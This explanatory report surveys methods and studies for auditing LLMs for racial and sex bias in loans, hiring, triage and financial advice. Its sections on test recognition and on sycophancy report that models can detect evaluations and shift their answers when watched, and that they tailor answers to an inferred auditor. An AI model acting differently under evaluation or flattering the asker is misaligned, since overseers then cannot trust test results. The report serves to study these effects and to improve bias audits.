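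Bowen and colleagues also argue that the higher rates do not reflect higher risk, because Black and White borrowers in a separate sample of 1,000 real loans fell behind on payments about equally often. This is weak evidence of equal risk. The estimated difference was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the true rate of falling behind could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points lower for Black borrowers to 9 points higher. The finding of unequal treatment doesn't depend on this comparison, since the two applications in each pair were otherwise identical.

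When Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest-rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. An instruction to obey fair-lending law reduced the gaps less, by about 70% for approvals and 30% for interest rates.

Cook and Kazinnik doubt that instructions are enough. They argue that the bias they found lies deep in the models' internal computations, so changing the prompt's wording may only mask it. In practice, a bank needs to test whether the gap stays closed on new loan applications under the final prompt. Bowen and colleagues' result for GPT-4 Turbo is encouraging on approvals, but the gap in interest rates remained, and they tried the instruction on only one of their eight models.

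Cook and Kazinnik's results show that the direction of a gap can depend on how much the prompt says about the applicant. They tested five downloadable models from mid-2024 at temperature zero. With a full financial profile and the applicant's race stated, all five suggested higher average rates for Black applicants, by 5 to 32 basis points. The race label changed the rate for between 17% and 42% of applicants, depending on the model. One model, Command R, suggested rates 23 basis points higher for Black applicants with the full profile, but 97 basis points *lower* when the prompt gave only a credit score and race. A bank that tested a shortened version of its application form could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that tested the real form.

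The largest comparison across generations of models concerns hiring, where the decision is also a yes or no about a person's file. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level jobs in the US. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and the models had to decide whether to invite the candidate to a telephone interview. The table shows seven of the models, with positive gaps favouring White names and negative gaps favouring Black names.

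| Model | Release | Invited only under the White name | Invited only under the Black name | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
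| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no significant gap in 2026. The other three models from 2026 still favoured Black names, and no model released after 2023 significantly favoured White names. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap.

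Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then improved. That is plausible, but they did not compare a model before and after such training, and they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also switched off the GPT-5 models' step-by-step reasoning, which an employer might leave on.

The gap alone can hide inconsistent decisions, as GPT-5.4 mini's result shows. The model gave different answers to the two members of 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These differences favoured each group about equally, so McNemar's test did not detect a bias. Yet a candidate rejected under one name and invited under another has reason to complain, whichever group benefits on average. An assessor should report the share of discordant pairs alongside the gap, and submit some identical files twice to see how much of that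 share is noise.

The direction of a model's bias can also change from task to task. Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured Black names in the hiring test, treated them like White names in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage approvals, and suggested slightly higher interest rates for applicants labelled Black in Cook and Kazinnik's test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B, favoured minority applicants in loan decisions too. Part of the variation may come from the tests themselves, since *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that the order and format of the questions could matter as much as the applicant's race. A bank therefore has to test the model it plans to use on its own task, because it can't infer how its mortgage model behaves from a hiring test or from a mortgage test of an older version.

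### Bias before the decision

Many lenders will use an LLM to prepare a file for a human underwriter. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on this kind of work. They added a deposit to an applicant's bank statement, varied only the sender's name, and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models picked out the added deposit in 15.7% of cases when the sender had an English name and in 74.0% when the name came from another language.

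The script in which a name was written had a large effect. The models flagged 92.4% of deposits when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9% when the same names were in Latin letters. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the names in Latin letters and 70% of those in other scripts. There were only ten names per language, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between scripts is far too large to be due to chance.

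The question asked which deposits *could* be foreign, which encourages models to include doubtful cases. An unfamiliar script on an American bank statement might also be weak evidence of a foreign sender, but a name in Latin letters is little evidence of where money came from. Millions of Americans have Spanish names, yet four of the seven models flagged at least 40% of deposits from people with Spanish names and far fewer from people with English names.

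Flagging a deposit as foreign affects the applicant who received the money, perhaps from a parent or a client. An underwriter who sees the flag may ask for more documents, and the applicant could lose the house because of the delay. Toles and colleagues did not measure such consequences, and a matched-pair test of the final recommendation could easily miss them. If the bank tests the recommending model on files that another model has already summarised, both files in a pair contain the same flag, or neither does. The bank therefore has to start each pair from the original bank statements and compare the results at every step.

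Toles and colleagues had the models rate their confidence in each deposit and kept only the most certain ones. This reduced the average difference between English and other names from 58 points to 33, which is still a large bias.

### What pairs cannot show

A model can treat groups unfairly even if it gives both members of every pair the same answer. Suppose it assigns a 10% risk of default to 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 80 of the women and 100 of the men then default. Replacing a woman's name with a man's would not change the estimate, so a matched-pair test finds no difference. But the women pay interest that covers 100 defaults when only 80 occur. The model is *miscalibrated* for women, meaning its risk estimates do not match how often they default. An assessor needs repayment records for each group to detect this.

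In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues found this kind of error in 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. The platform used a conventional statistical model, not an LLM. The model did not use race or sex, so changing either would not have affected its decisions. The researchers compared profits instead, because a lender that judges risk accurately should earn similar returns on loans to different groups. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers seem to have paid too little.

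Other explanations fit less well. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black borrowers and men were among its riskier groups, so their loans should have earned more. Differences in how people shopped for loans did not explain the gaps either. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same data. The substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The real loans showed the same pattern. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

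When Coots and colleagues added race and sex to their model, the estimates became accurate for every group. They calculated that approvals would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. But two people with identical finances would then get different prices because of race or sex, which a matched-pair test would detect and US lending law forbids. A lender may therefore be unable, with the information it has, to make accurate estimates for every group and also treat matched pairs alike.

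Matched pairs also miss the unequal effect of rules such as the one about time at an address, because both members of a pair have the same history. The bank has to compare approval rates between groups of its actual applicants and then check whether the rules behind any gap predict repayment. A comparison of profits like the one by Coots and colleagues cannot replace these steps, because it covers only the loans a lender granted.

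## Checking the audit itself: why bias tests disagree

Two tests of the same model can give opposite results about whom it favours. In one hiring study from 2024, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when they chose among several candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when they assessed candidates one at a time. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight such audits from 2023 to 2025. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the reverse, and two had mixed results. The audits used different models, files and questions, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences explains the conflicting results. A bank that doesn't know why the results differ could choose a test that its model passes, even by accident.

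### Changing the form of the question

Lukk gave 14 models the same 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that signalled the claimant's race and sex. The models favoured Asian claimants in one question format and penalised them in another. When they rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants on average, and Asian claimants 0.05 points more. When they ranked several appeals side by side, Black claimants did as well as White ones, but Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower, a small penalty equivalent to losing one place in about 7 of every 100 lists.

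Bias tests can give different results because some answer formats are coarser than others. Suppose two applications differ only in the applicant's name, and a model's assessments of them are 3.4 and 3.3. If the model must answer in whole numbers, both get a 3 and the test finds no gap. If it ranks them, the first applicant wins every time. A yes-or-no decision reveals the difference only if the cut-off lies between the two scores. A bank therefore has to test the format it will use, and should also test a finer one to look for differences that the first would miss.

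In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with publicly downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In each field, they gave each of 12 files 40 names in turn. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, answered yes or no to it, or ranked four files, with ties allowed. Vohra and Ravikiran planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in every field and format. None of these 36 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for their number.

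The direct test for a reversal was too imprecise to rule out one as large as Lukk reported. The separate results for each format rule out a ratings advantage as large as Lukk's 0.09 points in all three fields, but they rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's 0.067 places only in hiring. The smallest ranking penalties the test could reliably detect were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found in either field. A lender therefore can't cite this study as proof that a model ranks loan applicants fairly.

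Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's own appeals through their five models. Both original effects pointed the same way as before, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out zero. This is weak evidence that something in the charity appeals produces the reversal. Allowing ties may also have removed part of it. The study is also limited because the researchers used only 12 files per field and switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed. When they switched it on for two models, the advantage of Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

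Averaging over several models can hide a bias in one of them. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, for example, Qwen3.5 397B favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points. If the other four models had no gap, the average over all five would be about 0.2 points. Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test could miss an average that small, because it reliably detects only gaps of about 0.5 points or more, so the two studies need not conflict.

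The date of a test matters too. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide on investments in invented start-ups in September 2025 and again a year later. Only one of the original four models was still available under the same name and by the same route. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but about a fifth less than before.

### Different signals for the same group

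Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race only through names, as Lukk and Gao and colleagues did. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names with three other signals: African American English, the record of an earlier conversation with a Black or White user, and a direct statement of race. They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. For example, they asked whether an employer who doesn't pay overtime is breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex.

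In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, one signal showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage. A researcher who relied on a single signal would have contradicted the majority of signals in 32% of cases for race and 23% for sex.

Bias tests disagree partly because models often fail to connect a name with a race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. A test that uses names may find no gap because the model did not infer race from them. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether their models made that inference.

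A model can also treat people differently without identifying their group. OLMo 2 never classed a user as Black for writing in African American English, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. Dialect alters grammar and reading level, so the model may have responded to writing style. An applicant could still be refused a loan because of how their letter was written.

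Suppose a lender finds that approvals for Black applicants are 0.5 percentage points lower when race is signalled by name, 3 points lower when it is signalled by dialect in the covering letter, and 1 point higher when it is stated outright. The average, about 0.8 points lower, does not match any of the three results. As Tonneau and colleagues recommend, the lender should report each result separately. It should give most weight to the signals that appear in its real files, which here are names and dialect in letters.

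A bias test also needs several names for each group. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 12B rated other patients 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker, a White man, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, also a White man. A test that used only Greg Baker would have suggested a bias against White men that was mostly specific to his name.

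### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use, and they may answer more carefully when they do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model judges a randomly chosen test to be more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The newest model scored highest in each company's family of closed models.

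*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can change their answers when they recognise a test. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a high or a low answer would trigger a donation to a good cause. Most models shifted their estimates towards the answer that would trigger the donation. This bias shrank in almost every model when the prompt began with a note that it was a test of the model's behaviour. The estimates were not decisions about people, so the size of the effect may be different in lending.

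Models easily recognise bias tests that put identical applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models such requests and asked, in an open question, what each was for. In 89% of cases the models described a test of fairness or bias. When a multiple-choice question offered "a test of fairness" as an option, they chose it every time. The multiple-choice figure is inflated, though, because models also chose that option for 74% of disguised lists with no difference in race or sex.

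Tests with an obvious purpose also produced suspiciously equal results. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants. The typical model gave everyone the same amount in 100% of lists when the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, but in 2% when the appeals also described different situations. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise may be chance, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and random variation keeps such an average above zero even when no group has an advantage.

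Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the test, but also notes that an equal split is the right answer for identical appeals. Vohra and Ravikiran's results give some support to the second explanation. Their models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, including sets that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. On either explanation, such a test shows little about how the model treats real applicants, whose files differ.

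A disguised test mixes files of different quality and rotates the names, as in this example with four lists:

| | Strongest file | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List 1** | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| **List 2** | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| **List 3** | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| **List 4** | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

Across the four lists, each group's names appear once on each file, but no single list looks like a bias test. If the model ranks by quality alone, every group's average rank is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. If Asian applicants average 2.75, their names have moved them down a quarter of a place. Vohra and Ravikiran built their disguised lists this way, and when asked an open question, models described only 2% of them as fairness tests. The researchers also made placebo lists, in which all the names came from one group.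 Any gap in these lists is due to chance, so it shows how large a gap the method produces without bias.

### Who seems to be asking

Models also adjust their answers to who they infer is asking. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions on which American parties differ, and reported the results in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when it introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat.

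The default prompt was apparently not neutral. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer the unnamed asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. When asked separately, in an open question, who was asking, the models usually answered that it was a researcher, pollster or academic. Sycophancy towards that imagined person probably explains part of the measured leaning, but it may not explain all of it, because a model can also treat "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one.

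A lender could face the same problem if the test prompt mentions an audit and the prompt in daily use mentions a loan officer. Suppose the approval gap is 0.2 percentage points with the test prompt and 1.5 with the daily one. Applicants are affected by the 1.5-point gap, so the assessor should not mention an audit in the test prompt and should vary the description of the user.

### The order of the options

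In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The data are too imprecise to show that order mattered more, but it mattered about as much as any measured demographic difference.

An unbalanced list can therefore make a model seem more biased than it is. Suppose White applicants come first in 50% of lists and Asian applicants in 10%. White applicants then gain 0.044 places over Asian applicants from order alone (0.11 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.044), about two-thirds of the ranking penalty that Lukk found for Asian claimants. Randomising the order removes this error on average, and giving each group each position equally often removes it exactly.

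Order also matters when the list contains answers instead of people, as in "approve, refuse or refer". Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models on a total of 1,638,000 decisions with fixed answer options. On questions about social stereotypes, swapping the first two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. In another test, the models had to say whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. Swapping the sentences could move the result from 1.00 to 0.005. Those two results average about 0.50, which looks neutral even though position decided both answers. An assessor should run both orders and report how many answers change, as well as the average.

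Letting a model abstain can hide bias in a similar way. One commercial model answered "unknown" to 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, but the probabilities it gave the other answers still leaned towards the stereotype. A mortgage model that refers nearly every borderline file to an underwriter could likewise pass a test of approvals despite being biased.

### Checking that the test can find a bias

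A bias test may report no gap because it cannot detect one. To check, the assessor adds a known bias, called a planted disparity, to the data and sees whether the analysis recovers it. Suppose a bank has results for 1,000 pairs and changes 20 approvals under Black names to refusals. The measured gap should move by 2 percentage points. If it moves by only 0.3 points, the analysis is losing refusals somewhere, perhaps because a program discards answers it cannot read.

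Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 places in their triage rankings and measured them as 0.03, 0.08, 0.19 and 0.48. The estimates were close, but only the two larger ones were distinguishable from zero. The penalty in dispute was 0.067 places, which lies between the two smaller gaps, so the check does not show that the test could have detected it.

Changing the results also cannot show whether the model detected the names. To test that, the bank can instruct the model to favour one group. If no gap appears, the model either missed the signal in the names or refused the instruction, and the assessor has to find out which before trusting a result of "no bias".

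The files behind each comparison also need checking. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of the hiring files, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. The gap came from a fault in how they had assigned names to those files. Under the original wording, the files with Black names already averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared like with like, the new wording had an effect of 0.01 points.

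### Chance findings among many comparisons

At the usual 5% threshold, a model with no bias has a 5% chance of failing any one comparison. Over 36 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so their corrected threshold was 0.05/14, or 0.0036. Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041) and Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) both seemed to favour Black names at the usual threshold, but neither result was significant at the corrected one.

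Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/36. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. In lending, models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than White ones, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That corresponds to a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, which would be convincing on its own. But the limit for the smallest of 36 p-values is 0.0014, so the result was not accepted.

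Correction reduces false alarms but causes tests to miss some real effects. The hiring ratings showed almost the same advantage for Black applicants, 0.047 points, and it appeared in four of the five models. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that there may be a small, consistent effect.

Repeating identical prompts also helps auditors avoid mistaking chance for bias. In Young and Matthews' test, one small model, Ministral 3 14B, changed its decision on strong opioids in 16.0% of pairs of identical prompts. When the two prompts differed only in the patient's name, with each name from a different group, the decision changed in 18.9% of pairs. Without the 16.0% baseline, the 18.9% would look like a large effect of identity.

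### Deciding in advance how small a gap must be

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap until the data show one, so a bank can pass by testing too few files. In *equivalence testing*, the assessor first sets a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and the model passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this approach for regulatory audits because it makes the firm demonstrate compliance. Equivalence testing also avoids failing a model over a trivial gap that is statistically significant only because the sample is very large.

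In the usual version, the model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin on both sides of zero. In the mortgage test of Gemma 3 12B, the approval gap was 0.13 percentage points with a standard error of 0.31. The 90% interval is 0.13 ± 1.645 × 0.31, or about −0.4 to +0.6. Gemma would pass with a margin of 1 point and fail with a margin of half a point. Failing would not mean that Gemma is biased, only that 1,500 pairs were too few to show that any gap is below half a point. If a model has no gap, the number of pairs that gives it an 80% chance of passing is roughly

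n ≈ 8.6 × D / δ²,

where D is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the margin. At Gemma's rate of 1.5%, a margin of half a point requires about 5,200 pairs.

The choice of equivalence margin can change the conclusion, so the assessor has to fix it before seeing the results. Young and Matthews made 238 comparisons between groups using cases written by clinicians. For the decision to offer an opioid, 229 of the differences were equivalent to zero with a margin of 10 percentage points, but only 170 were with a margin of 5. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins in advance to match the sizes of Lukk's effects. Their first set of hiring rankings was too small to establish equivalence, so they added 12,000 ranked applications. This reduced the largest plausible penalty to 0.052 places, within the margin of 0.067. They disclosed that they had collected the extra data after seeing the first result,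 so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from a single test of planned size.

Researchers checking an earlier study can reuse its margin, but a lender needs one based on how a gap would affect its applicants. If a bank receives 100,000 applications a year from a minority group, a margin of half a percentage point would allow up to 500 extra refusals a year. The people responsible for the bank's lending should decide whether they could defend that number, and record their decision before the test begins.

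## Testing financial and legal advice given in free text

Someone who asks a model how to invest £20,000, or whether to fight an eviction, gets several paragraphs of prose. To compare the answers given to two clients who differ only in sex, an assessor first has to turn the prose into data, and doing this poorly can hide a difference between the answers or create a false one. The assessor also needs a standard of good advice, because both clients can get the same bad advice.

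### Turning an answer into data

The assessor decides before the test what to record from each answer. For investment advice, the record might look like this, with two invented answers to clients in identical circumstances:

| What the assessor records | Client described as a man | Client described as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 70% | 60% |
| Products | World index fund, bond fund | World index fund, fixed-term deposit |
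| Risk level, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Warnings | Prices can fall | Prices can fall; consult an adviser first |
| Tone | Gives instructions | Explains basic terms, makes suggestions |

Advice often contains ranges and conditions, so converting it into numbers requires fixed rules. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used a small model, GPT-5 Mini, to convert the advice of a larger one, GPT-5.2. Their rules turn monthly amounts into annual ones, ranges into midpoints and percentages into sums of money.

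In one case, GPT-5.2 advised a 22-year-old with an income of $29,480 and no savings to save 15% to 30% of it. GPT-5 Mini took the midpoint, $6,633, and put $1,000 into safe assets and $5,633 into stock funds, so the advice counted as 85% stocks. But GPT-5.2 had also recommended first building an emergency fund worth three to six months of essential spending. A human reader might have put most of the first year's savings into that fund.

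The assessor should therefore remove any mention of the client's sex from a sample of answers, have people convert the answers into figures, and compare these with the software's figures. It also helps to plant a disparity by changing "70% in stocks" to "60%" in copies of some answers, then check that the software finds a gap of 10 percentage points.

The formula for the number of pairs in a yes-or-no test also works here if s², the square of the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, replaces the share of discordant pairs:

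n ≈ 7.85 × s² / g²

If s is 12 percentage points, detecting an average gap g of 1.8 points takes about 350 pairs. Some repeats are needed to measure chance variation, but beyond those, new client files add more precision than repeats of old ones.

### When the client's sex changes the advice

In an early study, *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent GPT-4 2,400 requests for financial advice that hinted at the client's sex only through a stereotypically male or female profession. *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, by Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, reports that clients in "feminine" professions got less risky advice in a simpler and more patronising tone. However, a profession also indicates income and job security, which could justify some difference in risk.

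In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) changed a single word, "man" or "woman", in requests to 33 models from five companies. On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds than men. The gap appeared in both older and newer models. It shrank when the request included more information about the client, but did not disappear. If stocks earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, a gap of 1.8 points would leave a sum invested for 40 years a little over 3% smaller.

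Real clients also word their questions differently. Choukhmane and colleagues had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice, then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's answers from age 22. GPT-5.2 recommended a lower share of stocks and other risky assets in response to women's requests, so the simulated people who followed those answers had 4.1% less wealth at 60 than those who followed the answers to men's requests.

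To separate the client's wording from the model's reaction to the client's sex, the researchers took the 83% of requests that did not mention sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

risky share = β₁ × (a woman wrote the request) + β₂ × (the label said "woman") + a term for age, income and employment.

What women wrote accounted for −0.92 percentage points of the gap, or about two-thirds, and the label accounted for the other −0.54. Men mentioned stocks more often, for example, and women mentioned debt more often. A matched-pair test that changes only the label would detect only the smaller effect.

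Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether the effect of the label is unfair. GPT-5.2's advice may reflect a reasonable estimate of how much risk women want to take, or it may reflect a stereotype. An assessor can test the first explanation by stating the client's attitude to risk in every request. If the gap remains, that estimate does not explain it.

Human advisers treat women differently too. *Gender differences in financial advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) studied the minutes of about 27,000 real meetings and found that advisers recommended more expensive products to women. A bank that replaces advisers with a model should compare the fees on the products each recommends and the proportion of money each suggests investing in stocks.

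### The Indian benchmark and its headline figures

The largest gaps come from India. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The requests described invented clients by sex, age, education and employment, and in some parts of the dataset by caste or district, but did not state what the client owned. GPT-4o had to estimate each client's wealth, monthly income and savings, give advice, and then estimate the same three amounts again, assuming the client followed the advice.

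Mahajan reports that GPT-4o's estimates of "total resources" were 60.1% higher for men than for women before the advice and 46.8% higher after it. This total is the sum of the three estimates, so it oddly adds a month's income to a lifetime's wealth. The percentages compare averages, which were 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for women before the advice, and 386,900 for men and 263,600 for women after it.

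Another table in the same paper gives different averages for men and women, which imply gaps of about 48% and 38%. These agree with the table's averages by education and employment, so they probably cover all 1,404 answers in this part of the dataset. Mahajan does not explain why the headline averages differ. The gaps between the median male and female clients are much smaller, at 8% before the advice and 20% after it.

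The average is so much larger than the median because GPT-4o gave some older men very large fortunes. The table shows how much more it credited to men than to women at the four ages for which Mahajan gives results:

| Age | Total resources before advice | Total resources after advice | Monthly income before advice | Monthly income after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −5.2% | +14.5% | +6.0% | +16.8% |
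| 25 | −3.6% | +3.6% | −0.7% | +12.3% |
| 30 | −5.7% | −0.7% | −2.8% | +10.1% |
| 70 | +54.2% | +48.7% | +35.1% | +34.3% |

For young clients, the initial differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the best evidence of unequal treatment is in the last column. GPT-4o gave 25-year-old men and women nearly the same starting income, but projected that men would earn 12.3% more after following its advice.

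The clients' ages also cast doubt on Mahajan's conclusion that naming the client's district greatly reduces the gap between men and women. With districts named, men had 2.5% more than women before the advice and 7.9% more after it. But every client in that part of the dataset was 25, and the gap among 25-year-olds was also small when no district was named.

Mahajan also compared the wording of the answers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Answers to a man and a woman with the same profile averaged 0.44. This score alone doesn't show whether the client's sex affected the wording, because GPT-4o answered each request only once, and two answers to the same man might also score 0.44.

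The same gap in the design affects the judgements of tone. Mahajan had an LLM compare the answers in each pair. In the part of the dataset without castes or districts, it found bias in at least 94% of pairs at every level of education. A human review of 200 cases agreed with 97% of its assessments. In one pair, the answer to a man advised him to enrol in a government training scheme, while the answer to a woman suggested that she train in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts. But if the LLM can see which answer went to the woman, it may interpret chance differences as stereotypes. The assessor should hide the client's sex from the LLM and include pairs in which both answers went to the same client. If the LLM also found bias in, for example, 60% of those pairs, most of the 94% would be noise.

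A simple keyword search found smaller differences. Risky investments appeared in 52.6% of answers to men and 48.6% of those to women, and debt or credit appeared in 20.5% and 28.8%, respectively. These figures suggest that most answers covered similar topics, but they do not refute the judge's findings, because keywords miss tone.

### Describing inequality or passing it on

GPT-4o also assumed that clients from disadvantaged castes had less wealth. Indian governments classify people as Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes or, for everyone else, "General". GPT-4o estimated that after the advice, Scheduled Caste clients would have 114,000 rupees less than otherwise identical General clients. Such estimates could reflect existing inequality or pass it on.

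The model may be describing society. Women and people from the Scheduled Castes own less on average in India, so a lower estimate may be more accurate when the model has no other information about a client. Accuracy also protects clients, because someone with 5,000 rupees could be harmed by following a plan made for someone with 500,000. GPT-4o's estimates for different states closely followed their actual income per head, so it seems to have learned real differences in income between them. It also mentioned government schemes to 70.7% of Scheduled Caste clients, compared with 34.0% of General clients, which may be helpful because some schemes are reserved for disadvantaged groups.

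The other answer is that advice should be based on the client's own finances rather than an average. A wealthy woman who receives a plan meant for a poor one is worse off, even if the average is accurate. If the plan keeps her in low-return savings, it also contributes to the inequality it was based on. In many countries, a human adviser has to ask about a client's finances before recommending an investment, and a model could do the same. The state figures also don't show that the estimates for men and women are accurate, because Mahajan had no real data on the wealth of comparable people.

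The second answer is stronger for advice to individuals, because the missing fact is easy to obtain. The first is more persuasive when a government wants an estimate for a whole population. An assessor can separate the guess from the advice by running the test twice, once without the client's finances and once with them. If the gap in advice disappears when every client states the same wealth and income, the model was guessing the missing facts, and the bank can fix this by requiring clients to supply them. If the gap remains, the advice itself depends on sex or caste. Foltyn and Olsson's results suggest that investment advice has some of both problems.

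A client whose caste is unspecified shows what the model assumes by default. If it treated this client as a typical Indian, its estimate should be an average over the groups, weighted by their size:

estimate for an unspecified client = Σ (group's share of the population × estimate for that group).

India's population is roughly 30% General, 45% Other Backward Classes, 17% Scheduled Castes and 8% Scheduled Tribes. GPT-4o's estimates after the advice were 72,600, 114,000 and 113,100 rupees lower for the last three groups, respectively, than for General clients. If clients of unspecified caste reflected the population, their estimate would be about 61,000 rupees below the General figure. It was only 1,800 rupees below, with a 95% interval from 42,800 below to 39,200 above. GPT-4o seems to have treated these clients as General, perhaps because better-off people are more likely to use such a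 service. A poor client who doesn't mention their caste could get a plan they can't afford.

Mahajan did not include a client of unspecified sex, so the data cannot show whether the word "woman" lowered the estimates or the word "man" raised them. Estimates for such a client would only be a point of comparison, since the model's usual assumption may itself be wrong.

### Advice that is poor for everyone

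Advice can be the same for everyone and still be bad, and researchers who study investments often use "bias" to mean a departure from sound practice. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Copilot how to invest $10,000 for investors aged 15, 30 or 50 who wanted low, medium or high risk. Each model answered each of the nine combinations ten times, giving 270 portfolios. They compared these portfolios with a fund that holds shares from around the world, then told ChatGPT to avoid poor diversification, concentrated risks and active management.

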